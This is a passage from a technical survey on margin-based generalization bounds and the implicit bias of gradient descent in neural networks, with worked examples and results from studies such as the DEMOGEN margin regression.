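The number of parameters doesn't determine whether a network improves all its margins or sacrifices the large ones. The 400-channel network did sacrifice its large margins on CIFAR-100, which is harder to fit. ResNet-18, with 11 million parameters, improved all its margins on CIFAR-100 but not on Mini-ImageNet, which is harder still. Zhu and colleagues conclude that margins predict test error only when the network's capacity roughly matches the difficulty of the data. Their version of the bound treats the complexity of the normalized networks as a constant, and they argue that this fails when the networks become too expressive.

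The method failed only partly in wide networks. In one run with 400 channels, the margin at the 95th percentile identified both dips in the test error. More accurate estimates of the stretching factors also let the method work in wider networks, though it still failed once they were wide enough.

### Spectrally normalized margins

The normalization goes back to *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017). A bound on a deep network's error can't use the raw output margin, because rescaling the weights could make the bound arbitrarily low without changing the test error. Vaishnavh Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), also states that the bound isn't valid without normalization.

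Take a network with weight matrices A₁ to A_L and n training inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, the following holds for every such network and every γ > 0:

test error ≤ (share of training points with output margin ≤ γ) + Õ(‖X‖ R ln W / (γn) + √(ln(1/δ)/n)).

‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of the training inputs, and W is the largest number of units in any layer, counting the input. If every input has length B, then ‖X‖ = B√n, and the main term is about BR/(γ√n). The form is the same as in boosting: a share of points below a threshold, plus a penalty that shrinks as the threshold rises and as the training set grows. What is new is R, the spectral complexity:

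R = (∏ ρᵢ‖Aᵢ‖_σ) × (∑ (‖Aᵢᵀ − Mᵢᵀ‖₂,₁ / ‖Aᵢ‖_σ)^(2/3))^(3/2).

- ‖Aᵢ‖_σ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.
- ρᵢ is the largest factor by which the nonlinearity after the matrix can stretch a displacement. For a ReLU it is 1. The product over all layers is therefore a Lipschitz constant for the network.
- Mᵢ is a reference matrix that one has to choose in advance. Zero will do for an ordinary network. For a residual network, whose layers add a correction to their input, the identity matrix is a better choice.
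- ‖Aᵢᵀ − Mᵢᵀ‖₂,₁ is easiest to read when Mᵢ is zero. Take the vector of incoming weights for each unit in the layer, and add up the lengths of these vectors.

The ratio inside the sum measures how widely a layer spreads its strength over different units and directions. When Mᵢ = 0, the ratio is 1 if only one unit has nonzero weights, and W if the weight matrix is an identity matrix of width W.

A small example is a network with two linear layers. The first doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. The second computes the scores 3h₁ + 4h₂ and 0. The spectral norms are 2 and 5, so their product is 10. The lengths of the weight vectors add up to 3 in the first layer and 5 in the second. Dividing these sums by the spectral norms gives 1.5 and 1, so the second factor of R is (1.5^(2/3) + 1)^(3/2), or about 3.5, and R is about 35. At the input (2, 1) the scores are 16 and 0,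 so the output margin is 16 and the spectrally normalized margin is 16/35, or about 0.46.

Doubling the second matrix doubles the output margin and R. Multiplying the first matrix by 10 and dividing the second by 10 changes neither. In both cases the normalized margin stays at 0.46.

The product overstates the network's sensitivity even in this small example. The score difference, 6x₁ + 4x₂, changes by at most √52 (about 7.2) per unit of movement, not 10.

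The proof by Bartlett and colleagues introduces the product of the layers' spectral norms into the bound. They replace each layer with the nearest entry on a finite list of approximations, then count the networks that can be built from the lists. A small error in an early layer passes through all the later ones, and each can magnify it by up to its spectral norm. Keeping the final error small therefore takes a much longer list when the later norms are large. They also prove that for ReLU networks whose spectral norms multiply to at most r, the capacity to fit random labels is at least proportional to r, so a better proof couldn't remove the product for that class.

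*A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (2017) proves a bound similar to that of Bartlett and colleagues by a different method, based on how far the outputs move when the weights change slightly. Bartlett and colleagues show that this bound is never tighter than their own.

They also measured the normalized margins of a version of AlexNet, an image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 once with the true labels and once with random ones. The network trained on random labels cannot generalize, because its labels are unrelated to the images. The two networks had similar raw output margins, but after normalization the margins were clearly smaller for the network trained on random labels. Normalized margins were much larger for MNIST, an easy dataset of handwritten digits. For CIFAR-100 they were about as small as for CIFAR-10 with random labels, and test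 error was also high. The norms of the weights kept growing throughout training, but the normalized margin distribution stabilized.

This is good evidence that the normalization removes something irrelevant, but it comes from one architecture and a few very different datasets. Comparing results across such datasets is a much easier test than ranking many networks trained on the same data, which Jiang and colleagues later tried with a related measure.

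In a smaller experiment on robustness, Bartlett and colleagues added uniform noise of scale 0.15 to CIFAR-10 images. The noise changed the predicted label for 5.86% of the 100 images with the lowest margins, compared with 0.04% of high-margin images. So output margins contained some information about sensitivity to noise within that network, but random noise is a much weaker test of robustness than an adversarial perturbation.

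### A bound based on the input margin

Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, prove a generalization bound in terms of the input margin itself, which needs no such normalization.

Suppose every training point has an input margin greater than γ. We can cover the input space with balls of radius γ/2, assign each input to one ball that contains it, and divide the inputs assigned to each ball into cells by their true label. Points in the same cell have the same label and lie at most γ apart.

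If a cell contains a training point, the network classifies every other point in that cell correctly, because the points are too close together for the decision boundary to pass between them. Errors can therefore occur only in cells without training points. When there are few cells and many training points, a new point is unlikely to land in an empty cell.

The number of cells is at most the number of classes, N_Y, times the covering number, which is the smallest number of balls of radius γ/2 that cover the inputs. With m training points, a general theorem by Xu and Mannor then gives

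generalization error ≲ √(2 ln 2 × N_Y × covering number / m),

plus a small term for the probability that the training set is unrepresentative. The depth and width of the network don't appear. (Sokolić and colleagues define generalization error as the size of the difference between training error and expected error.)

The weak point is the covering number. Images have thousands of coordinates, but natural images may vary in far fewer independent directions. Call this number k, the intrinsic dimension. A line of length 1 needs ten segments of length 0.1, a square needs a hundred small squares, and a cube needs a thousand small cubes. In general, for data on a well-behaved k-dimensional surface, the covering number for balls of radius ρ is at most (C/ρ)^k, where C depends on the surface. Substituting ρ = γ/2 gives

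generalization error ≲ √(2 ln 2 × N_Y × (2C/γ)^k / m).

The bound scales as γ^(−k/2), so halving the margin γ doubles the bound for k = 2, multiplies it by 32 for k = 10, and multiplies it by about a thousand for k = 20. Keeping the bound unchanged would take 2^k times as many training points.

With 50,000 training images, ten classes and C = 2γ, the bound is about 0.017 × 2^k. At k = 5, it limits the error to about 53%. At k = 6, it is above 1 and therefore vacuous, since an error rate can't exceed 1.

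The theorem also requires every training point to lie more than γ from the boundary. It therefore depends on the smallest margin, so a single misclassified training image makes this version inapplicable.

Sokolić and colleagues connect their generalization bound to output margins through three lower bounds on the input margin. The tightest divides a multiple of the output margin by the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian near the training point. The Jacobian is the matrix of rates at which each score changes with each input coordinate. A weaker bound uses the largest such norm over a region containing all the inputs. The weakest is the Lipschitz lower bound from earlier, with the product of the spectral norms as the constant. Sokolić and colleagues turned the Jacobian version into a training penalty.

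The theorem shows that sufficiently large input margins imply a small generalization gap, but it doesn't establish the converse. This matters for the relation between generalization and robustness because the theorem is compatible with an accurate network whose training images all lie very close to the boundary. It gives no useful bound on the generalization gap of such a network.

### The all-layer margin

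The connection between margins and error is much simpler for linear classifiers. Up to constants and smaller terms, the test error is at most 1/√n times the root mean square of the ratio of the classifier's norm to its output margin. In *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, Wei and Ma (2019) looked for a definition of margin that would give deep networks a bound of the same form.

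Their all-layer margin is the size of the smallest set of perturbations, applied to all the layers at once, that makes the network misclassify an example. Write the network as layers f₁ to f_k, and let δ₁ to δ_k be the perturbations. The simplest version of the definition computes

h₁ = f₁(x) + δ₁‖x‖,

hᵢ = fᵢ(hᵢ₋₁) + δᵢ‖hᵢ₋₁‖ for the later layers,

and takes h_k as the scores. The all-layer margin m(x) is the smallest value of √(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δ_k‖²) for which these scores give the wrong class. Multiplying each perturbation by the length of the layer's input means that a layer with large inputs gets proportionally large perturbations.

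A network that multiplies its input by 3 and then by 2, and predicts class 1 if the result is positive, gives the input 1 a score of 6. With perturbations, the first layer returns 3 + δ₁, and the second multiplies that value by (2 + δ₂) as long as the value is positive. The score can reach zero only if δ₁ falls to −3 or δ₂ falls to −2. The smaller of these perturbations has size 2, so the all-layer margin is 2, while the input margin is 1.

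For networks that classify every training point correctly, Wei and Ma prove that

test error ≲ (C₁ + … + C_k)/√n × √(average of 1/m(x)²) × log² n,

plus a small term. Cᵢ measures the complexity of layer i and typically grows with the norm of its weights. The complexities appear as a sum, where earlier bounds had a product.

The difference comes from how the proof handles approximation errors. Suppose we replace layer i with an approximation whose output is off by at most εᵢ times the length of the layer's input. A perturbation δᵢ of size at most εᵢ can have the same effect. Replacing all the layers therefore changes the all-layer margin by at most √(ε₁² + … + ε_k²). The proof doesn't need a separate calculation of how much the later layers magnify the error, because the definition of the margin already accounts for it.

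m(x) is still small if later layers greatly magnify small changes, because a small perturbation then causes an error. Its advantage is that it depends on how the network behaves around each training example, whereas the product of norms uses the worst-case magnification at every layer. Wei and Ma bound 1/m(x) above by a polynomial in the reciprocal of the output margin and the sizes of the hidden representations and of the Jacobians between layers. The bound doesn't grow exponentially with depth if these quantities are moderate on the training data, which needs checking for each network.

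Averaging 1/m(x)² also makes the bound less sensitive to a single small margin than a bound based on the smallest margin, but the effect can still be large. Suppose the margins in the earlier example, 2 for 999 training points and 0.01 for one, are all-layer margins. The smallest margin would contribute a factor of 100, whereas the root mean square of 1/m is about 3.2. Without the outlier it would be 0.5, so one point still makes the bound more than six times larger.

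Wei and Ma extend the theorem to test error under adversarial perturbations. It takes the same form, with the worst value in the neighbourhood of each training example in place of the value at the example itself. Earlier work had shown that the standard proof technique, applied to output margins, can't avoid the product of norms in the robust setting. Here, robustness on new data follows from stability around the training data when every layer is perturbed. (Wei and Ma also trained networks to enlarge the all-layer margin.)

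### How loose the bounds are

The spectral bound can be vacuous even if no layer stretches its input. In a network with ten layers of 500 units, each with a weight matrix that preserves all lengths, the product of the spectral norms is 1. But each ratio in the second factor is 500, so R is 10^(3/2) × 500, or about 15,800. With 50,000 training inputs of length 1 and output margins of 1, the main term is 15,800/√50,000, or about 71, before including the constants and logarithms.

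In real networks, Zhu and colleagues estimated the product at around 10³ rather than 1, using an accurate method. The quicker method they used for most of their experiments gave values that rose from about 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ as the networks got wider. They could still use these values to follow trends within one training run, where a constant factor makes no difference, but not to bound the error.

Researchers have more recently tried to reduce the complexity term while keeping its general form. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) gives a bound whose complexity term can approach the rank of each weight matrix, which is the number of independent directions in its output. A layer with 500 units and a rank of 20 would then count as much simpler than its size suggests. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) still describes a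 good network as one with low spectral complexity and a high margin. *When Quantum Meets AI* (2026) extends the covering argument to quantum neural networks.

### Can this kind of bound work at all?

A bound that is far too large could still be informative if it rose and fell with the true error, but in 2019 Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter reported that existing bounds can fail to do so. When they trained networks on more data, the test error fell and the norms of the weights grew, in some cases fast enough that the bounds increased despite the division by √n.

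Nagarajan and Kolter also argued that the trouble might lie in uniform convergence, the principle behind most of these bounds. To prove a bound by uniform convergence, one defines a class of networks and shows that, for a typical training set, no network in the class has a training error far from its true error. They constructed learning problems in which this fails even if the class contains only the networks that gradient descent finds.

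A simplified version of their argument needs only a linear classifier. Each input consists of a signal, equal to 0.07 times the label (+1 or −1), and a random noise vector with 10,000 coordinates and a length of about 1. Training adds up 100 inputs, each multiplied by its label, which amounts to one step of gradient descent from zero.

- On a new example, the signal contributes about 0.5 in favour of the correct label. The noise contributes a random amount of about 0.1, because the new noise is almost perpendicular to the old. An error would take a deviation of five times the usual size, so the classifier is almost never wrong.
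- On a training example, the noise also matches itself, which adds about 1. The total is 1.5.
- Now reverse the noise in every training example and leave the signal and label alone. The match becomes a mismatch, the total is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the classifier gets practically all of these examples wrong.

The reversed dataset is exactly as probable as the original because the noise is symmetric. So for any typical dataset, the classifier trained on the reversed version misclassifies nearly all of the original but classifies nearly all new data correctly. A bound that covers every classifier in the class must therefore allow for a gap of almost 100% between training and test error, even though all of them have low test error.

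Jeffrey Negrea, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy replied in 2020 that uniform convergence can still help if we apply it to a simpler substitute for the trained classifier. In the example, we can build the substitute by deleting the noise weights and keeping only the signal. The substitute makes no errors on either the original or the reversed dataset, so a uniform bound works well for it, and it agrees with the trained classifier on nearly all new inputs. It is difficult to find a suitable substitute for a real network, because nobody can identify the weights that hold the noise.

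In 2024 Michael Gastpar and colleagues proved a limit on generalization bounds that holds however the bounds are derived. It applies to any bound computed from the training set and the trained network alone, including the margin bounds. In the overparameterized setting, where the network could fit many different labellings, no such bound can be close to the true error for every data distribution and every learning algorithm.

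A bound computed only from the training set and the trained network can't be tight in every case, roughly because different data distributions can produce the same training set and the same network. Under one distribution, the network has learned the true rule, and its error on new data is zero. Under another, the labels are coin flips that the network has memorized, and its error is about 50%. The bound has the same value in both cases, so to be valid in the second it must be at least about 50%, which is far too high for the first.

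Using information about the learning algorithm has limited benefit. Gastpar and colleagues show that if an algorithm performs well on certain families of distributions, no generalization bound can be tight for that algorithm on all distributions, though they note that their results can be interpreted in other ways. The results don't rule out tight bounds under assumptions about the data, and coin-flip labels are unlike the labels in typical image classification. But a margin bound that is both valid and tight for overparameterized networks must use some information beyond the training set and the weights.

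## Theorems on the margins that gradient descent produces

Margin bounds relate a network's margins to its error, but they don't predict which margins training will produce. A network with more parameters than training examples can usually fit the examples in infinitely many ways, with boundaries that pass close to the examples or far from them. Gradient descent reaches some of these networks rather than others, even if the training loss has no term for the distance to the boundary. Researchers call this tendency implicit bias.

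The implicit bias of gradient descent leads to the largest possible input margin for linear classifiers, but a closely related bias can lead to small input margins in two-layer networks, even when they classify new data almost perfectly.

### Linear classifiers

Take two classes with labels y = 1 and y = −1, and a linear score w·x, with b = 0 for simplicity. An example's output margin is y(w·x), and its logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)). Only the direction of w affects the predictions, so if w classifies every training example correctly, 2w does too. The output margins of 2w are twice as large, so its loss is lower. The loss therefore has no minimum, and gradient descent keeps making w longer.

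Soudry and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that this direction converges to that of the maximum-margin separator, the one a support vector machine picks. This happens because each example pulls on w with strength roughly e^(−margin). Suppose two examples have output margins of 1 and 2 when w has length 1. The first pulls about 2.7 times as hard as the second. Once w has grown to length 10, the margins are 10 and 20, and the first pulls about 22,000 times as hard. In the end, only the examples closest to the boundary influence the direction of w.

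### Homogeneous networks

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended this result to networks in which multiplying all the parameters by c multiplies the output by c^L, for some fixed L. An example is the two-layer ReLU network

f(x) = Σ vⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·x + bⱼ),

where each hidden unit, or neuron, has a weight vector wⱼ, a bias bⱼ and an output weight vⱼ. Here L = 2, because both layers contribute a factor of c.

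Growing weights can inflate the output margins of such a network too, so Lyu and Li divide by the size of the weights. Let θ be the list of all the parameters, and ‖θ‖ the square root of the sum of their squares. The normalized output margin is

min over training examples of yᵢ f(xᵢ) / ‖θ‖^L.

(The spectrally normalized margin divides by a product of layer norms instead.)

Their analysis includes gradient flow, an idealized version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the training loss is low enough, a smoothed version of the normalized output margin increases over time. The weights keep growing, and later work by Ji and Telgarsky showed that their direction converges. It converges to a KKT point (after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker) of this problem:

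minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example.

This is the support vector machine's problem with θ in place of w. A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for a solution, but it may not be even a local optimum. At such a point, θ is a weighted sum of the output's gradients at the training examples whose output margin is exactly 1. These examples correspond to the support vectors.

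Lyu and Li suggested that training for longer might make networks more robust, because margins and robustness are closely related. The relation holds for a linear classifier, where ‖θ‖ is the length of w and the normalized output margin is therefore the distance to the boundary. In a deeper network, the distance depends on how steep the score is near the input, and two networks with the same ‖θ‖ can have very different slopes there.

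### A larger output margin with a smaller input margin

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, give an example in which the two kinds of margin conflict. It has 100 training inputs, each with 100 coordinates. Input j is 10 in coordinate j and zero elsewhere. The first 50 inputs belong to class 1 and the rest to class −1. Two networks each have one neuron per coordinate, and both add the outputs of the neurons for class 1 and subtract those of the neurons for class −1.

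- In network A, neuron j computes ReLU(0.2xⱼ − 1).
- In network B, it computes ReLU(0.1xⱼ).

Both networks give every training input an output margin of 1.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared parameters | 204 | 101 |
| Normalized output margin | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| Input margin | 5 | 1.4 |

In network A, the negative bias keeps each neuron at zero until its coordinate exceeds 5. A small perturbation therefore affects only one neuron, and the shortest way to the boundary is to lower the 10 to 5. In network B, the other 99 neurons are on the verge of becoming active. Adding 0.2 to each of the 50 coordinates for class −1 lowers the output for a class 1 input by 50 × 0.02 = 1, which brings the input to the boundary. This perturbation is only 0.2 × √50, or about 1.4, long. If the example had 10,000 coordinates, the input margin would be 50 in network A but still about 1.4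 in network B.

The negative biases that make network A robust also add to ‖θ‖. A preference for small parameters therefore works against them.

### Nearly orthogonal training data

The example doesn't show that training would lead to a network like B, but Vardi and colleagues also prove a general theorem. It concerns m training inputs of length √d in d dimensions, at nearly right angles to each other. If p is the largest inner product between any two of them, in absolute value, the theorem requires

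m ≤ (d + 1) / (3(p + 1)).

Each class must also make up at least a fixed share of the examples.

For such data, there is a robust network with one neuron per training input, in which changing any training input's predicted class requires a perturbation of length proportional to √d. This is the best possible up to a constant, because inputs from opposite classes are only about that far apart. But in every two-layer ReLU network at a KKT point, a perturbation of length at most a constant times √(d/m) is enough to change the predicted class. If m is proportional to d, that length stays bounded as d grows.

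The perturbation points along the sum of all the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. Subtracting it from any class 1 input, or adding it to any class −1 input, changes the predicted class. The same perturbation works for every network that gradient flow can converge to on these data, whatever its width or starting weights. Experimenters had already found single perturbations that fool a trained network on many images, and perturbations that transfer from one trained network to another.

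In 2022, Vardi and colleagues trained two-layer networks on random points with random labels, with dimension d between 100 and 1,000. The theorem covers only about √d such points, but they used up to d^1.5. A single perturbation, much shorter than √d, still changed the network's predictions on at least 92% of the training points. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

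Because the labels were random, though, these experiments can't tell us whether a network that generalizes well would have the same weakness.

### Accurate on new data and close to the boundary

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, prove that it can. Their data form k clusters, whose centres have length √d and are nearly orthogonal. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of at most 1 per coordinate scatters the points around each centre, and all the points in a cluster have the same label. With high probability over the training set, three things hold:

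- Every two-layer ReLU network at a KKT point classifies nearly all new points correctly, whatever its width. This takes about k(ln d)² training examples, close to the minimum, since any method needs at least one example from each cluster.
- There is an accurate network with k neurons in which changing the answer on a typical new point takes a perturbation longer than √d/8.
- In the networks at KKT points, a perturbation of length at most a constant times √(d/k) changes the answer on nearly all new points. (The constant depends on how evenly the clusters are divided between the two classes.)

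The small perturbation points along the sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label. A linear classifier shows why this direction is so effective. With 100 exactly orthogonal clusters in 10,000 dimensions and no noise, each centre has length 100 and any two are about 141 apart, so a boundary could lie about 70 away from every centre.

Adding up the centres, each multiplied by its label, and dividing by 10,000 gives w. The score w·x is 1 or −1 at every centre, with the right sign. But the length of w is 0.1, so the boundary is only 1/0.1 = 10 away from each centre. A step of length 10 against w moves a class 1 point by 1 unit along each of the 100 centre directions. Each of these moves lowers the score by 0.01, so together they lower it by 1.

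The robust network has one neuron per cluster, with a negative bias that keeps it at zero for points from other clusters. At a cluster's centre, only that cluster's neuron is active. Its output is 2 and its slope is 0.04, so the decision boundary is at a distance of 50.

Frei and colleagues show that a network at a KKT point has the same weakness as the linear classifier, even though the network is nonlinear. The KKT conditions make each neuron's weight vector a combination of training inputs. Taken together, the neurons with positive output weights have a large component along every class 1 centre, and those with negative output weights have one along every class −1 centre. A step along the summed centres therefore changes the contributions from all k clusters at once.

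The data alone don't force the boundary to be this close. If the clusters are tight, a 1-nearest-neighbor classifier is also accurate, and changing its prediction takes a perturbation proportional to √d. In this setting, the implicit bias of training accounts for both the network's accuracy and its small input margins.

### Feature averaging

The KKT conditions constrain the network as a whole but don't specify what its individual neurons look like. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) conjectures that if the initial weights are small, every neuron that contributes much to the output ends up pointing along the average of one class's cluster centres.

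Their explanation concerns the start of training, when the weights are still tiny and mostly change direction rather than length. Among the examples that activate it, a neuron with a positive output weight turns towards those in class 1 and away from those in class −1. With a ReLU, these examples all count equally, however near they are, so the neuron moves towards the class average.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved a version of the conjecture in *Feature Averaging*. They follow gradient descent for a finite number of steps, rather than gradient flow in the limit, but train only the first layer. When training starts from small random weights, each neuron's weight vector comes close to a multiple of the sum of the cluster centres in its class, an effect they call feature averaging. The trained network classifies unaltered data almost perfectly, but its robust accuracy is almost zero for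 perturbations of the order of √(d/k).

### Finer labels

If averaging is the problem, labels that distinguish the clusters might prevent it. Li and colleagues trained a network to predict which of the k clusters a point came from, then summed the predicted probabilities for the clusters in each class to get a two-class answer. They prove that each neuron aligns with a single cluster centre and that the classifier withstands perturbations of size proportional to √d.

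The finer labels don't guarantee robustness by themselves. Li and colleagues construct another network that also predicts the clusters almost perfectly, but each neuron's weight vector has the sum of its class's cluster centres added to it, which makes the network fragile again. Gradient descent doesn't produce this network, so in this case its implicit bias favours robustness.

The idea was also tested on real images. One ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10's ten original labels, and another on two labels that each covered five of the classes. When both networks were used to classify images into the two groups, the one trained on ten labels had higher robust accuracy under ℓ2 attacks. The same was true on MNIST, where the two groups were odd and even digits.

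This supports the theory, but the practical benefit is probably limited. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers already train on ten labels, yet the standard one on RobustBench has zero robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks. Either ten labels are far too coarse, or feature averaging only partly explains the small margins.

### A different activation function

Min and Vidal kept the two class labels but changed the neurons. For an input of length 1, their polynomial ReLU multiplies the usual ReLU output by cos^(p−1) of the angle between the input and the neuron's weight vector. Setting p = 1 gives the ordinary ReLU, while a larger p makes a neuron respond much less to inputs that aren't closely aligned with its weight vector.

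This changes the early phase of training. Suppose a neuron's weight vector has a cosine of 0.8 with one cluster centre and 0.4 with another from the same class. With p = 1, the two centres count equally in the sum that rotates the vector. With p = 3, their contributions are weighted in proportion to 0.8² and 0.4², so the nearer centre counts four times as much and the vector tends to align with it.

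Min and Vidal work with centres of length 1. The averaging classifier withstands perturbations up to a length of about 1/√k, and the classifier with a separate direction for each cluster withstands perturbations up to about 0.71. With 100 clusters, that is 0.1 against 0.71. In 2024 they proved this for classifiers that they had built by hand. That training would reach these classifiers was a conjecture, which they supported with a partial analysis and simulations. In 2025 they proved for data of this kind that gradient flow with a polynomial ReLU finds an optimally robust classifier without training on adversarial examples, as Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, report. (A GMM is a Gaussian mixture model, the technical name for noisy clusters like these.)

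So the small margins are not a consequence of gradient descent alone. They also depend on the activation function.

In the 2024 experiments, two-layer networks trained to classify MNIST digits as odd or even were more robust when p was larger, and slightly more accurate than the ordinary ReLU network. But their neurons didn't align with individual digits, so the proposed mechanism doesn't fully explain the improvement. Min and Vidal suspect that the polynomial ReLU helps because it keeps the hidden representations more varied.

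### From the theorems to practical networks

Lyu and Li's theorem covers homogeneous deep networks, but all the proofs of small input margins are for two-layer networks. Those proofs also require data much tidier than photographs. Even with exactly orthogonal clusters and noise at the maximum level, Frei and colleagues' condition would require about 50 million dimensions for ten clusters, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. In 3,072 dimensions, the condition allows at most nine clusters, even if the points lie only about 1 unit from centres of length 55.

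These conditions are sufficient for the proofs, but the effect seems to be more general. Li and colleagues observed feature averaging in a simulation with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions and noise at the maximum level. Min and Vidal found that MNIST images roughly fit the assumption after the average image is subtracted. Images of the same digit tend to be strongly correlated, and images of different digits weakly or negatively correlated. For photographs, they used representations from a pretrained network instead of pixels.

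The condition on the clusters also implies that a linear classifier can separate the two classes. Frei and colleagues conjecture that their results extend to many more clusters, where no linear classifier would work.

Training time is another gap between theory and practice, because the KKT theorems describe a limit that gradient descent may approach extremely slowly. Vardi and colleagues had to keep raising the learning rate until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰ to get close to that limit.

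*On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) analyses a case in which gradient descent converges to the best possible boundary. The network has two neurons, and the only training points are −1 and 1, so the best boundary is at 0. After t steps, the boundary's position is roughly a constant set by the initial weights, divided by the total size of the two neurons' weights. Those weights grow only in proportion to ln t, so halving the boundary's distance from 0 requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million, and then to a trillion to halve it again. In simulations with common ways of choosing the initial weights, convergence was often even slower.

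The paper argues that larger networks are unlikely to converge faster, because part of a larger network could have the same slow dynamics. This is plausible, but the proof covers only the two-neuron network.

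## Predicting the generalization gap across many trained networks

The theorems don't establish how closely margins and generalization are related in networks trained on real images. Researchers have studied this by training hundreds of networks with different settings, computing margins on the training images alone, and checking whether the margins predict each network's generalization gap.

### From margins to a predicted gap

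In 2018, Jiang and colleagues did this with 756 networks, which they released as a public collection called DEMOGEN.

| Networks | Number | Test accuracy | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-layer convolutional networks, CIFAR-10 | 216 | 60% to 90.5% | 1 to 35 |
| 32-layer residual networks, CIFAR-10 | 216 | 83% to 93.5% | 6 to 13.5 |
| 32-layer residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 324 | 12% to 73% | 1 to 75 |

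To get such different gaps, Jiang and colleagues varied the hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. These included the width of the layers, the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and whether to use data augmentation (training on shifted, cropped and mirrored copies of the images). They also trained some of the convolutional networks on data with 20% of the labels corrupted. They trained every combination of settings two or three times.

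Their method has five steps:

1. Pick four layers of the network: the input and three hidden layers at even intervals. Every network then yields the same number of measurements, however deep it is.
2. At each of these layers, compute the linearized distance for every correctly classified training image, and divide it by the spread of the representations at that layer.
3. Summarize each layer's distances with five statistics: the median, the lower and upper quartiles, and two "fences" that mark how far the margins extend beyond the quartiles, leaving out extreme outliers. Four layers give 20 statistics, θ₁ to θ₂₀.
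4. Take the logarithm of each statistic.
5. Fit a linear regression, choosing the constants a₁ to a₂₀ and b that minimize the squared error of

predicted gap = a₁ ln θ₁ + … + a₂₀ ln θ₂₀ + b.

Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying powers of the margins. If a statistic's coefficient is −0.1, for example, doubling the statistic from any starting value lowers the predicted gap by 0.1 × ln 2, or about 7 percentage points.

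R² measures the quality of the fit. It is 1 minus the sum of the squared prediction errors divided by the sum of the squared deviations from the average gap. Suppose three networks have gaps of 10, 20 and 30 points and the predictions are 12, 20 and 28. The squared errors add up to 8 and the squared deviations to 200, so R² is 0.96. An R² of 0 means the predictions are no better than guessing the average gap every time, and a negative value means they are worse. Because extra statistics always improve the fit a little, Jiang and colleagues report an adjusted R² that corrects for the number of statistics. With 216 networks and 20 statistics, the correction only lowers a value of 0.946 to 0.94.

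The table gives the adjusted R² for the full method, for versions with one part changed, and for three rival measures.

| Predictor | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Residual, CIFAR-10 | Residual, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Distances not normalized | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| No logarithms | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Five moments in place of quartiles and fences | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
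| Best single layer (5 statistics) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| Best 4 of the 20 statistics | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Spectrally normalized margins (5 statistics) | 0.73 | – | – |
| Input margins estimated from the Jacobian (5 statistics) | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Large-margin training loss at the same four layers | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Jiang and colleagues left out the spectrally normalized margins for residual networks because it isn't clear how to apply that bound to residual connections. They also concede that its inventors designed it as an upper limit on the error, not as a prediction. The comparison is somewhat uneven too, since the full method uses four times as many statistics. With only four statistics it still beats the spectral margins on the convolutional networks, 0.89 to 0.73, but those were the best four out of 20, which also gives it an advantage.

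In cross-validation, which fits the regression to 90% of the networks and tests it on the other 10%, the full method's R² is 0.90, 0.81 and 0.96 in the three collections. The R² for the Jacobian margins and the large-margin loss is negative in all three.

### What the regression relies on

No single layer gives the best fit for all three collections. The deepest of the three hidden layers fits best for the two CIFAR-10 collections, at 0.86 and 0.44, but worst for CIFAR-100, at 0.54, where the earliest hidden layer reaches 0.95. The input layer alone reaches 0.77 and 0.16 for the CIFAR-10 collections and 0.82 for CIFAR-100.

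The regression gives each statistic its own positive or negative coefficient, so input margins can help its predictions even if they shrink as accuracy rises. The input-layer figures therefore don't imply that networks with larger input margins generalize better. In the three networks described earlier, the input margins shrank slightly from the least to the most accurate network, while the hidden margins grew.

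The fitted coefficients suggest that the overall size of the margins matters surprisingly little. For the convolutional networks, the five coefficients at the input layer are −0.002, 0.458, −1.60, 2.41 and −1.29, in order from the lower fence to the upper one. They nearly cancel, with a sum of about −0.02. Doubling every input margin would add ln 2 to all five logarithms and lower the predicted gap by less than 2 percentage points. Doubling every margin at the earliest hidden layer would actually raise it, by 3 or 4 points. The prediction depends much more on the shape of each distribution, such as how far the upper quartile lies above the median. (Statistics this closely related tend to get unstable coefficients, so one shouldn't read much into any individual value.)

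This may also be why normalization makes so little difference. Dividing a distance by the spread s of its layer subtracts ln s from its logarithm. If the coefficients for that layer add up to zero, these subtractions cancel and normalization doesn't change the prediction. A regression on logarithms can therefore remove most of a layer's arbitrary scale without normalization.

### Relatives and common causes

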